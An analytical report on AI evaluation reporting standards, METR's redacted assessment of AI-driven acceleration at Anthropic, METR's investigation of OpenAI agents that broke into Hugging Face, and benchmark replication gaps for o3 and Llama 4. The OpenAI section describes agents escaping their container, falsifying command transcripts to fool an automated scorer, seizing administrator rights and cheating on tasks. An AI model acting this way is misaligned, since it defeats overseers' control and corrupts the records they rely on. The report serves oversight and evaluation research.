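Several groups have tried to standardize what evaluators report. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) focus on the circumstances of a test. They propose that evaluators report six things: who they are, what they tested, how they tested it, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. They also propose that evaluators justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

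STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, is narrower and more exact. It has 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities. A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum requirement and a full point for meeting its fuller one. The information must be in the developer's report itself, so a link to another paper earns no points. STREAM also calls for developers to state what evidence would have changed their conclusion and whether they decided this before the test.

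In May 2026, OpenAI published its playbook for outside tests of abilities and safeguards, mainly for models that use tools over many steps. The playbook sets no scores, but OpenAI asks evaluators to state which claim the test supports and how they checked for cheating, refusals, leaked questions, broken tasks and sandbagging.

| Information | Audit cards | STREAM | OpenAI's playbook |
|---|---|---|---|
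| Checkpoint | Scope of the test | Version, and whether it matches the released one | Model |
| Safeguards | Whether the evaluator's access included them | Which were active, and any attempts to bypass them | Configuration tested |
| Reasoning setting | Not listed | Not listed separately | Required |
| Harness | Left to standards for each type of test | Prompts, tools and supporting software | Harness and tools, and why they suit the claim |
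| Budget | Evaluator's computing power, time and funding | Token or time limits | Turns, tokens, time and cost |
| Attempts | Left to standards for each type of test | Number of runs and margin of error | Attempts and retries |
| Scoring and exclusions | How to interpret the scores | Scoring method, graders and choice of questions | How cheating and other distortions affected the score |
| Access to reasoning | Level of access to the model | Not listed | Not on the list, though OpenAI offers reasoning records where needed |
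| Evaluator's independence | Background, selection and payment | Affiliations of graders and question-writers only | Not listed |

OpenAI's list is the most useful for repeating a test of an AI agent because it covers the harness and budget in the most detail. However, evaluators test OpenAI's own models, and the list makes every disclosure subject to "any security or confidentiality concerns". It also does not settle how outsiders should test for misaligned behaviour. STREAM has the best rule for identifying the checkpoint, and of the three, only audit cards cover who chose and paid the evaluator. An evaluator would do best to combine all three.

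McCaslin and colleagues state that STREAM measures the quality of reporting, so a developer can satisfy it with a badly flawed evaluation as long as readers have enough information to find the flaws.

### How published reports measure up

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on a scale from 0 to 2, and the average was 0.86. Evaluators did fairly well at describing what they had tested (1.25), but poorly on access and resources (0.35) and on selection and payment (0.15). Outside evaluators did not reliably score higher than developers. For example, METR's report on o1 scored 0.78, while Google's report on Gemini 1.5 scored 1.44.

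Reed and colleagues, who had also helped to write STREAM, used its 23 criteria to assess OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Eight criteria were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were at best partly met. No report met the other seven, which included giving an example question and describing in full how the testers had drawn out the model's abilities. The best-documented test in the Gemini report met only five of the 19 criteria that applied to it, even counting those it partly met.

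The omissions could change a reader's view of the danger. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other papers, the model scored higher than the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The experts had taken a harder version of one test, so the comparison isn't exact. All three reports came out before STREAM, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed.

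A much larger survey suggests that the problem persists. Reuel and colleagues collected about 102,000 public results for 5,816 models, covering some 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and measure. Of these combinations, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test. Every result from a test of AI agents lacked the evaluation plan and the limits on the model's effort. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outsider had reported results. The outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers none. The survey drew much of its data from databases and leaderboards, so it may have missed settings that appear only in a developer's own documents. Even so, a reader who starts from a public score will usually be unable to repeat the test.

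### What can stay secret

The risks of leaking test questions and releasing dangerous transcripts are good reasons not to publish everything. Published answers can spoil a test even if they never enter the training data, because a model with web access may look them up. When METR tests an openly available model, it looks for a hosting company that will not keep the data from its private tasks. Theft is also a risk. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys, though only for public models. Developers may also consider their methods for getting the best performance from a model commercially valuable.

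Most of the nine items reveal none of this. An evaluator can state the checkpoint's label, the reasoning setting, the token limit, the number of tasks and attempts, the scoring rule and the number of excluded runs without disclosing any questions. If the evaluator used an open-source harness, it can name the harness. It can also give the result under each reasonable scoring rule, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

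Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons, but readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a series of steps. Publishing one question would settle that, with far less risk of contaminating later tests than publishing all 33. McCaslin and colleagues accept an example with the pathogen and laboratory steps blacked out, provided it still shows how hard the task is. If a method is too dangerous to describe even in outline, they suggest that the developer show it to an independent body, which then confirms publicly that the work was sound.

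For released models, METR also publishes its analysis code and raw data, so others can repeat the calculation and look for errors like the statistical mistake METR corrected in March 2026, which had affected its time horizons. For a confidential test, an evaluator could publish a table that gives each task a code number and lists how long the task takes a human, the outcome of each run and whether cheating was suspected. With such a table for GPT-5.6 Sol, anyone could recalculate all three horizons without seeing a question or a transcript. They would still have to trust METR's judgment about which runs involved cheating, because checking it requires reading the transcripts.

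## Judging a report whose evidence has been redacted

Redactions seldom affect all of a report's conclusions equally. A reader can therefore check each conclusion separately by writing down exactly what the evaluator concluded, marking the evidence shown for it, asking what hidden fact could reverse it, and looking for a second source. Two METR reports from 2026 are good tests of this procedure. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from a November assessment of how far AI speeds up its research. OpenAI removed much less from an August investigation of its agents' misbehaviour, but the agreed scope left out important questions, and the agents had falsified some of the records.

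### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), Anthropic invited METR to examine its internal data and interview its staff while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, worked there from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that the team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, the computing power used to train models, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

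Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what Anthropic offered, which includes measures from different stages of training, the company's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model. But Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither requested nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. METR worked entirely from records and interviews, so nobody can rerun its assessment as they could a model test. The only way to check it directly is to analyse the same records again.

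### How firm is "twice as fast"?

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times that rate. That range is a judgement based on everything METR saw, including evidence that readers can't see.

The public evidence is mainly a calculation. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into one score for each model, and Anthropic has its own version of this index, called AECI. METR estimated that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At that pace, according to Bot Mutiny, one year brings roughly as much progress as two years did before.

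The true uncertainty is wider than this interval. Brinsa explains that the interval covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models for the calculation. When METR changed its assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean there was hardly any acceleration to explain.

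The result also depends on the period METR used for comparison, because Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a time before late 2025. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic's score rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 points a year afterwards, a ratio of 1.9. If the earlier rise would have been 13 points a year without the slow stretch, the ratio would drop to about 1.5, even though the recent pace is the same.

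METR's figure was only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggested that the benchmarks may have understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make 1.9 too high. Alternatively, it suggested, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the lower figure may be weak evidence about Anthropic.

METR's estimate of AI's share of the acceleration, a guess of about 80% by October 2026, is even less certain. If the causes simply add up and the overall rate has doubled, AI contributed 0.8 times the old rate and everything else contributed 0.2, so Anthropic would have reached 1.2 times the old rate without AI. At the ends of METR's range, 1.3 and 3, AI's contribution would be 0.24 or 1.6 times the old rate. The largest plausible effect is thus nearly seven times the smallest, even if the 80% is exactly right.

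METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but other causes remain possible. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and the company's staff did not agree on how much AI had contributed. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The figure also doesn't measure the acceleration itself, since a person who sets up experiments 12 times faster may still have to wait for a training run to finish.

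### What Anthropic removed

METR disclosed in its redaction summary that Anthropic removed a majority of the most informative evidence. Readers can use METR's table of what it could and could not discuss to find the gaps in the visible argument. Together, the table and descriptions elsewhere in the text cover every redaction that METR considered important to its conclusions.

Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions, that the information could speed up other developers, applies equally to evidence for and against acceleration. A result showing that a training method works would help a rival whether it raised or lowered METR's estimate. Removing only information that could help rivals wouldn't necessarily slant the remaining evidence in one direction, but outsiders can't confirm that Anthropic removed nothing else.

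In a letter to a committee of the British House of Commons on 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the unredacted report. Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, replied the same day that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the material, but that Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence. Byrne asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

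Byrne's argument is stronger. Anthropic's stated reason is about rivals, and a committee that keeps the report secret doesn't inform them. The company could reasonably worry about leaks, but White doesn't raise that concern in the letter.

### Which conclusions can a reader check?

The table applies the four steps to the main conclusions. The conclusion about bottlenecks is in Mowshowitz's wording, and the hidden facts in the third column are hypothetical.

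| Conclusion | Evidence a reader can see | Hidden fact that could reverse it | Possible second source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models are improving faster than before October 2025 | The AECI estimate, its interval and the results under other assumptions | The unreleased models do well on benchmarks but no better in use | Tests of those models, or of their successors after release |
| The rate has about doubled | The same figures, which allow anything from 1.1 to 2.9 | Internal training measures point to a smaller change | A second reader of the internal data |
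| AI causes most of the acceleration | METR's reasoning, with some remarks and polls from staff | A new training method or extra staff explains most of it | Similar studies at other developers |
| Faster growth in training compute is not the cause | METR's confident statement | The internal compute figures are incomplete | Good outside estimates of Anthropic's computing power |
| METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration | Very little, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks | Internal forecasts show a shortage of something research needs | The pace of later models |

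A reader can partly check the claim of faster improvement, since benchmark scores for released models are public. But Mowshowitz points out that, from those models alone, one can still argue that progress jumped once, with the Mythos model, and otherwise kept its old pace. The scores of unreleased models make a lasting change more plausible, but outsiders can't reproduce them. The evidence for a doubling is weaker, and readers have to take the claims about causes and bottlenecks almost entirely on trust.

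A reader has to trust that Anthropic gave METR accurate data, that METR described it honestly, and that METR interpreted it well. METR's record of contradicting developers supports its honesty. Its interpretation is harder to accept on trust, because METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence "had multiple plausible interpretations" and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Another competent reader of the same data might have settled on 1.4. According to Brinsa, METR said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal."

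A reader considering what hidden fact could reverse a conclusion can also consider who it was hidden from. If Anthropic hid a fact only from the public, METR has already taken it into account, and the conclusion is wrong only if METR misjudged it. But a fact that METR never saw could make the conclusion wrong even if METR made no mistakes. A redaction summary covers only what the company cut from the report, so to judge what the evaluator didn't see, a reader also needs to know which requests the company declined and which tests the evaluator never ran.

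The best available second source is METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues. It comes from the same organisation but covers public models, which others can test. According to Newsroom America, the length of task that models could complete had doubled every four months in METR's original results, and the update showed some abilities still growing exponentially. This supports rapid progress on checkable tasks but not acceleration, which would require the doubling time to shorten, for example from four months to two. The update also gives a reason not to extend the estimate to all research, since models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

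Anthropic's broad agreement with METR is weaker support than it looks. Anthropic has seen all the evidence, so its agreement makes it less likely that the redacted part plainly contradicts METR. But the company may gain from a finding that its research is speeding up, because it had just sold shares to the public and was urging the whole industry to slow down. Its agreement would be stronger evidence if the finding were clearly against its interests.

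### How commentators used the estimate

News coverage soon played down or dropped some of the limits on the figure of two. Chan and Huamani began their Associated Press report by saying that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, and mentioned only further down that the figure was restricted to well-specified tasks. Newsroom America wrote that, according to the study, AI might be speeding up progress by a factor of two. That would attribute the whole increase to AI, whereas METR attributed about 80% of it to AI and called even that share substantially uncertain.

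Mowshowitz gave METR's range of 1.3 to 3 but labelled it a confidence interval, which makes a team's judgement look like a statistical result. He also wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own successors, less than a year away. Beyond METR's estimate, this requires that the acceleration continues and that no bottleneck stops it, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Benjamin Todd's forecast has the same weakness. He extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data on automation and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027.

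Other readers used the report more cautiously. Peter Wildeford concluded that the acceleration is visible only if one counts unreleased models. Cotra compared the report with Anthropic's safety policy and found that the company appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The report also surprised some experts, including Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

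Mowshowitz thought METR was implying that the redactions hid a stronger case. The hidden evidence was certainly more informative to METR than what it could publish. But METR's central estimate already includes that evidence, so a reader who raises the estimate because of it counts it twice.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hjalmar Wijk and Cotra of METR, and Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August. Cotra takes a favourable view of the report's transparency, but helped to write it.

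OpenAI had planned only a two-day visit at the end of July. For that visit and a second one in early August, it supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A search like that misses anything the searcher didn't think to look for. The investigators noted such limits in their draft reports, and OpenAI invited them back in mid-August with a larger set of 1,196 transcripts. It had found these through a simpler search for agents that had used the agents' main message board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts.

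METR then tested whether this set was complete. It drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the command that had written each one. It concluded that agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages, and that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. A sample of 100 has a margin of error of about six percentage points for a share near 90%. The test was perhaps the most valuable step in the investigation, because METR didn't have to take the company's word that it had handed over nearly everything.

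The additional data also corrected a basic mistake. Until their third visit, the investigators had thought that a recurring term referred to a project phase, when it was the name of an agent. They made this error because they were working from too small a part of the record, not because anything had been redacted.

Even the full set was too large for three people to read, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. OpenAI supplied about $400,000 in API credits, and the investigators delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, with uneven results. One agent missed a large amount of data while making a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The reading agents also tended to adopt the perspective of the agents they were reading about, which made some deceptive behaviour look more innocent.

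GPT-5.6 Sol was itself the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but was not confident that it would have detected them. If OpenAI had agreed to share the transcripts, having another developer's model reread a sample would have been a fairly cheap second source.

### What the scope left out

METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, covering the models and prompts involved, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment and collaboration, and, at OpenAI's request, the effect of the test itself. The scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a broader pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat.

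The choice of questions can affect what readers think caused the cheating. METR could explain that the test encouraged cheating because many of its tasks were impossible to complete as instructed, but it could not investigate how training had encouraged it. Readers who forget this may put too much of the blame on the test. OpenAI also removed some context about how the main model had been trained and used, which leaves readers with slightly less information about the role of training.

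OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's report except the general scope and terms of the work. It limited the public report to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although METR's private report had more than a hundred. METR paraphrased some of the others and marked them as paraphrases. METR's redaction summary reported no problems apart from redactions that the text itself describes. This is good evidence that OpenAI didn't conceal an important finding within the scope of the work, but it isn't evidence about questions METR never investigated.

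OpenAI's own report on the incident has to be judged separately from METR's outside investigation, because METR did not see the report before publication or set out to confirm its claims.

### Falsified records

Re-analysis relies on transcripts showing what the model did, but in this incident they did not always do so. Some agents escaped the container, the closed-off workspace where they were supposed to run, and replaced part of the system that carried out their commands. An agent could then appear to run one command while running another. In one test, the visible command should have printed "REAL", but the transcript showed "SPOOFTEST".

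METR found clear signs of such falsification in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7% of the set. The true number is probably somewhat higher, because METR searched with a program based on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the program missed some cases that the investigators already knew about. Every falsification METR found was small and easy to spot, and the agents' stated aim was to deceive an automated scorer, not people.

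METR looked for subtler falsification and found none, though it acknowledged that successful tampering might not show in the transcript. It argued that agents would be unlikely to go straight from crude tests to perfect concealment, so investigators should have seen some cases in between. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on a search that had already missed crude cases.

A second reader of the same transcripts would see the same false entries, so two readers could agree and both be wrong. But the agents had to set up the falsification with commands that remained visible, and they showed no interest in altering the record of their own reasoning. A reader can therefore use an agent's reasoning to detect a false command, although future agents may be more careful.

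A better check is a record that the agents could not alter. The messages on the board were only a partial check. METR could compare them with the transcripts, but by 19 July agents had gained administrator rights on the system that held the messages, and OpenAI did not copy the messages until 20 July. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had changed anything important, but could not rule it out. Hugging Face's own logs are a second source for the events there, and they are outside OpenAI's control. Hugging Face reported cutting off access on 13 July, which matches the transcripts.

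When a report relies on the records of a capable agent, a reader should also ask whether the agent could have changed them. The answer depends on where the developer stored the records, which permissions the agent had, and how soon someone made a copy. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts it gave METR, which addresses tampering by the company but can't rule out tampering by the agents.

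### Can an investigation on these terms be independent?

Critics of the investigation say few other industries would call its arrangement with OpenAI independent. OpenAI set the dates under investigation, had to approve the questions, could redact the report, and controlled whether the investigators would get access again. The investigators also relied on OpenAI for free credits and higher limits on how fast they could use its model. Some critics want a body like the one that investigates American air crashes, with guaranteed access and control over its own reports.

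METR acknowledged in a footnote that it knew its report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. It also changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI's feedback. But it stood by its substantive claims, and pointed out that OpenAI had answered questions openly and supplied more data on request.

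OpenAI's repeated invitations to return are good evidence that it wasn't trying to hide the main events, so METR's factual findings deserve considerable trust. By METR's own account, the report's emphasis deserves less, so readers should look at the numbers and examples before accepting its description of how serious something was. The report can't answer questions outside its scope, however honest METR was.

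METR had described a more thorough kind of investigation on 28 July, the day before it agreed on the scope with OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR proposed that companies keep systematic records of incidents and that independent researchers lead the investigations of the worst ones, or at least review them in depth.

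| What METR proposed | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Running all the models involved and trying to reproduce the behaviour | No access to the internal model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, with most of the relevant activity in the agreed period |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
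| Searching the training data for similar incidents | Outside the scope |
| Removing parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changes | Outside the scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

The lack of access to the main model is the most serious of these gaps. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This may have been a sensible precaution, but it prevented METR from testing any explanation of the behaviour. For example, investigators could read that an agent cheated because it thought its task was impossible, but to test this they would have had to give the same model a possible task and see whether it still cheated.

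METR also proposed narrower first investigations that could establish basic facts quickly, and the August report fits that description. It is a good source on what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. Its evidence on why they did it comes mostly from the agents' own reasoning and from features of the test. A later investigation of their training could change the explanation for their behavior without contradicting METR's factual findings.

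## Repeating the test on the released model

No outsider could run the internal model behind the Hugging Face incident, but anyone with an API account can test a model that is on sale. Such a repeat tests the public model directly, but it tests a finding about an earlier checkpoint only if nothing important changed in between. A second score may be lower than the first for at least six reasons:

- The developer may have trained the model further.
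- The public version may spend less computing effort on each question.
- Safeguards added for the release may make the model refuse some questions.
- The second tester may use another harness, or lose answers to technical faults. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, API errors led the group to mark 21 of 290 mathematics problems incorrect for a preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model scored 10%, but would have scored 17% if it had solved all 21.
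- The questions may have changed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records that a June 2026 update of the same test addressed errors in 42% of its problems.
- The difference may be due to chance.

### OpenAI's o3, December 2024 to April 2025

The best-documented case is o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI announced on 20 December 2024 and released in mid-April 2025. OpenAI ran the model on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems that typically take a specialist several hours each, and announced a score of 25.2%. Earlier models had solved no more than 2%. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in a livestream that o3 got over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that it did a lot of computing on each question.

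The nonprofit ARC Prize ran the other test, ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI models. ARC Prize tested the unreleased model, which it calls o3-preview, at OpenAI's invitation. Four months later, Epoch and ARC Prize tested the released o3.

| Test | Unreleased model, December 2024 | Released model, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 25.2% (OpenAI's test) | About 10% (Epoch's test) |
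| ARC-AGI-1 | 76% with limited computing, 88% with the limits lifted (ARC Prize's tests) | 41% at low effort, 53% at medium effort (ARC Prize's tests) |

ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) also describes an attempt to test o3 at its highest effort setting. The model returned answers to only 37 of the 100 tasks and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize left this result off its leaderboard because the model was more likely to solve the tasks it returned first. Its score on all 100 tasks would have been about 30% if it had failed all the missing ones and about 93% if it had solved them. Marcus's *OpenAI’s dirty December o3 demo doesn’t readily replicate* quotes ARC Prize's Mike Knoop as saying that the attempt used up a test budget of more than $50,000.

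OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and other products, and that it offered less computing power than o3-preview had. OpenAI also said that it had trained o3-preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset but had not trained the released model directly on the test. Any of these differences could have lowered the score, and ARC Prize could not separate their effects without access to o3-preview.

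Epoch suggested that its FrontierMath result may have differed from OpenAI's because OpenAI used a stronger harness, allowed more computing, or tested the model on an earlier set of 180 problems instead of the 290 in Epoch's test. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) also pointed out that both the model and the test had changed.

The new questions can't explain the whole gap if Epoch built its larger set by adding to the original 180. A score of 25% on the original set means about 45 correct answers. Epoch later made ten problems public and left them out of its private set, so at least 35 of those 45 would still have been in the private set. The released o3 solved only about 29 of the 290 problems in that set. A change in the model, the harness or the effort must account for much of the difference.

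Epoch's token limit may have contributed. In November 2025, Epoch raised the limit tenfold, to 1,000,000 tokens per problem, because models increasingly exceeded the old one. If the old limit already applied in April, o3 had about 100,000 tokens per problem.

Marcus presents the April results as a failure to replicate the December demonstration. That is fair as a judgement of the product, since customers could not buy what OpenAI had shown. It would be wrong to conclude that the ARC-AGI scores were false, because an outside organisation had measured them. The public evidence for 25.2% on FrontierMath is weaker, because only OpenAI saw those runs. But OpenAI had published a lower figure in December too, and BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* notes that this lower figure matched Epoch's later result. Readers who remembered only the higher figure were more surprised in April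 than they needed to be.

### The dispute over who owned the questions

FrontierMath's independence came into question before Epoch AI could test o3. Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems. OpenAI had the problems and solutions, except for a planned set of 50 for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 and received permission shortly before OpenAI announced o3.

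Many of the more than 60 mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know that OpenAI was paying for the work or would see it. Fortune (2025) called the affair "a bit of a benchmarking scandal." Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu admitted that the group should have pushed harder for openness, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Besiroglu also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's score but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until Epoch had tested the model on problems whose solutions OpenAI didn't have.

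The scores give some evidence against memorisation. A model that had memorised hundreds of solutions should need little computing to reproduce them, yet OpenAI's lower December figure and the released model's score were both about 10%. The scores don't rule out subtler help, since a company with the questions and answers can try many prompts and effort settings and announce the combination that works best, without training on a solution. Epoch's planned set of 50 problems would test for both possibilities, because a model with an unfair advantage should do noticeably worse on problems whose solutions its developer has never seen.

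Epoch's disclosures have since become clearer. When xAI paid for an evaluation of its Grok 4 model in 2025, Epoch disclosed the payment and said it had signed no non-disclosure agreement and would publish the results however they turned out.

### Could the gap be chance?

The usual check is the two-proportion test. Suppose a model answers x₁ of n₁ questions correctly in the first test and x₂ of n₂ in the second. The two scores are p₁ = x₁/n₁ and p₂ = x₂/n₂, and the combined score is p = (x₁ + x₂)/(n₁ + n₂). The test divides the gap by the size of gap that chance typically produces:

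z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

If the model's true ability was the same in both tests, z is above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about 5% of the time. Most researchers treat a result outside those limits as a real difference.

For o3 on FrontierMath, 25% of 180 is 45 and 10% of 290 is 29. (The announced 25.2% would be 45.4 correct answers, so it can't come from a single run on these 180 problems, though it could be an average of several.) The combined score is 74/470, or 15.7%. The formula's denominator is 0.0346, so z is 0.15/0.0346, or 4.3. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 70,000 pairs of tests. The 95% confidence interval for the true gap runs from 8 to 22 percentage points.

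The table gives the same calculation for ARC-AGI-1 and for two invented cases. At medium effort, o3 returned no answer on seven tasks, and ARC Prize scored them as incorrect. The third row therefore shows the result if o3 had solved all seven.

| Comparison | First score | Second score | z | Probability of a gap this large by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 on FrontierMath | 45 of 180 | 29 of 290 | 4.3 | 0.001% |
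| o3 on ARC-AGI-1, limited computing against medium effort | 76 of 100 | 53 of 100 | 3.4 | 0.07% |
| The same, with the seven missing tasks counted as correct | 76 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 2.4 | 1.5% |
| Invented scores on the 48 private problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier | 14 of 48 | 9 of 48 | 1.2 | 23% |
| Invented scores on a 40-question test | 20 of 40 | 16 of 40 | 0.9 | 37% |

As the last row shows, a 10-point gap on a small test is weak evidence of a change. A model that scores 50% and then 40% on 40 questions may have become much worse, stayed the same or improved, because the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 32 points to a rise of 12. Each test would need about 190 questions for a drop from 50% to 40% to pass the 1.96 limit. Many tests of dangerous abilities are far smaller, such as Anthropic's 33-question test on biological weapons.

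Epoch's set of 50 problems has the same weakness. If a model scored 25% on 250 problems whose solutions OpenAI had, its score on the other 50 would have to be about 13 points lower before the gap could be distinguished from chance. The set could reveal widespread memorisation but would probably miss a modest advantage from having the solutions.

The formula assumes that the questions in each test are independent draws from a similar pool, so running the same 40 questions ten times doesn't count as testing 400. When both tests use the same questions, looking only at those where the results differ is usually better, but this requires a result for every question, which evaluators often keep confidential. Comparing many benchmarks also produces false alarms. With ten independent comparisons and an unchanged model, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%.

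A large z makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show which of the other five reasons apply. For o3, several applied at once.

### Repeats that agreed

Agreement is most informative when the two tests differ in only one important way. Epoch made such a comparison with DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model whose weights are public. To keep its problems secure, Epoch ran the model through the hosting company Fireworks instead of DeepSeek's own API. It first compared the two services on public benchmarks and found that the model performed equally well on both. This was good evidence that Fireworks had not weakened the model, so Epoch could use Fireworks for the private problems. But Fireworks had a very high rate of API errors, so Epoch repeated each failed request until it worked and scored the model on a random sample of 100 problems, which made the score less precise.

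The match between OpenAI's lower December figure for o3 and Epoch's April result is weaker evidence, because the model changed between the two tests and the questions and harness probably did too. Such changes can cancel out, as when a better model with a smaller budget scores the same as a worse model with a larger one. The match makes it unlikely that OpenAI's lower figure was badly inflated, but it doesn't show that the December and April models were equally good.

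Even a developer may get a different result when it repeats its own test. When OpenAI launched o3, it reported that the model correctly answered 49% of SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Four months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) listed o3's score as 54%. OpenAI explained that its comparisons used the latest versions of live models, so the values might differ slightly from those at launch.

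### Llama 4 and the best of 27 versions

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick with a score of 1417 on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. But that score belonged to what Meta's announcement, quoted by Willison, called "an experimental chat version", which ranked second on the site. The standard version, which people could download, ranked 32nd when the site's operator, LMArena, tested it a few days later, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

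The cause is easier to identify here than with o3. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental version to please human voters. It also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the experimental version gave long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. When LMArena adjusted its ranking for length and formatting, that version dropped from second place to fifth, so presentation explains part of its success. The Decoder cautions that the scores of neighbouring models often differ only marginally, so the fall of thirty places exaggerates the difference in quality.

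Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that Meta had trained the models on test sets and blamed uneven early results on hosting services that had not yet adjusted their software. The software may well explain some poor scores elsewhere, but it doesn't explain why Meta advertised a score from a version it had not released.

Meta tested 27 private models on Chatbot Arena in the month before it released Llama 4, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025). The site let a few favoured developers test several models at once, publish the best score and withdraw the rest. The model on the public leaderboard was also not guaranteed to be the one available through the developer's API.

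Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if every measurement is honest. Suppose 27 versions of a model each have a true score of 50% on a test of 100 questions. Chance spreads their measured scores around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the best of the 27 will average about 60%. If someone then tests the same winning version on new questions, its expected score is 50%, about 10 points lower. Arena scores are based on far more than 100 votes, so chance inflates them less. But real versions also differ in quality and style, and a developer with 27 to choose from can pick the one Arena voters like best without making the model better for anyone else.

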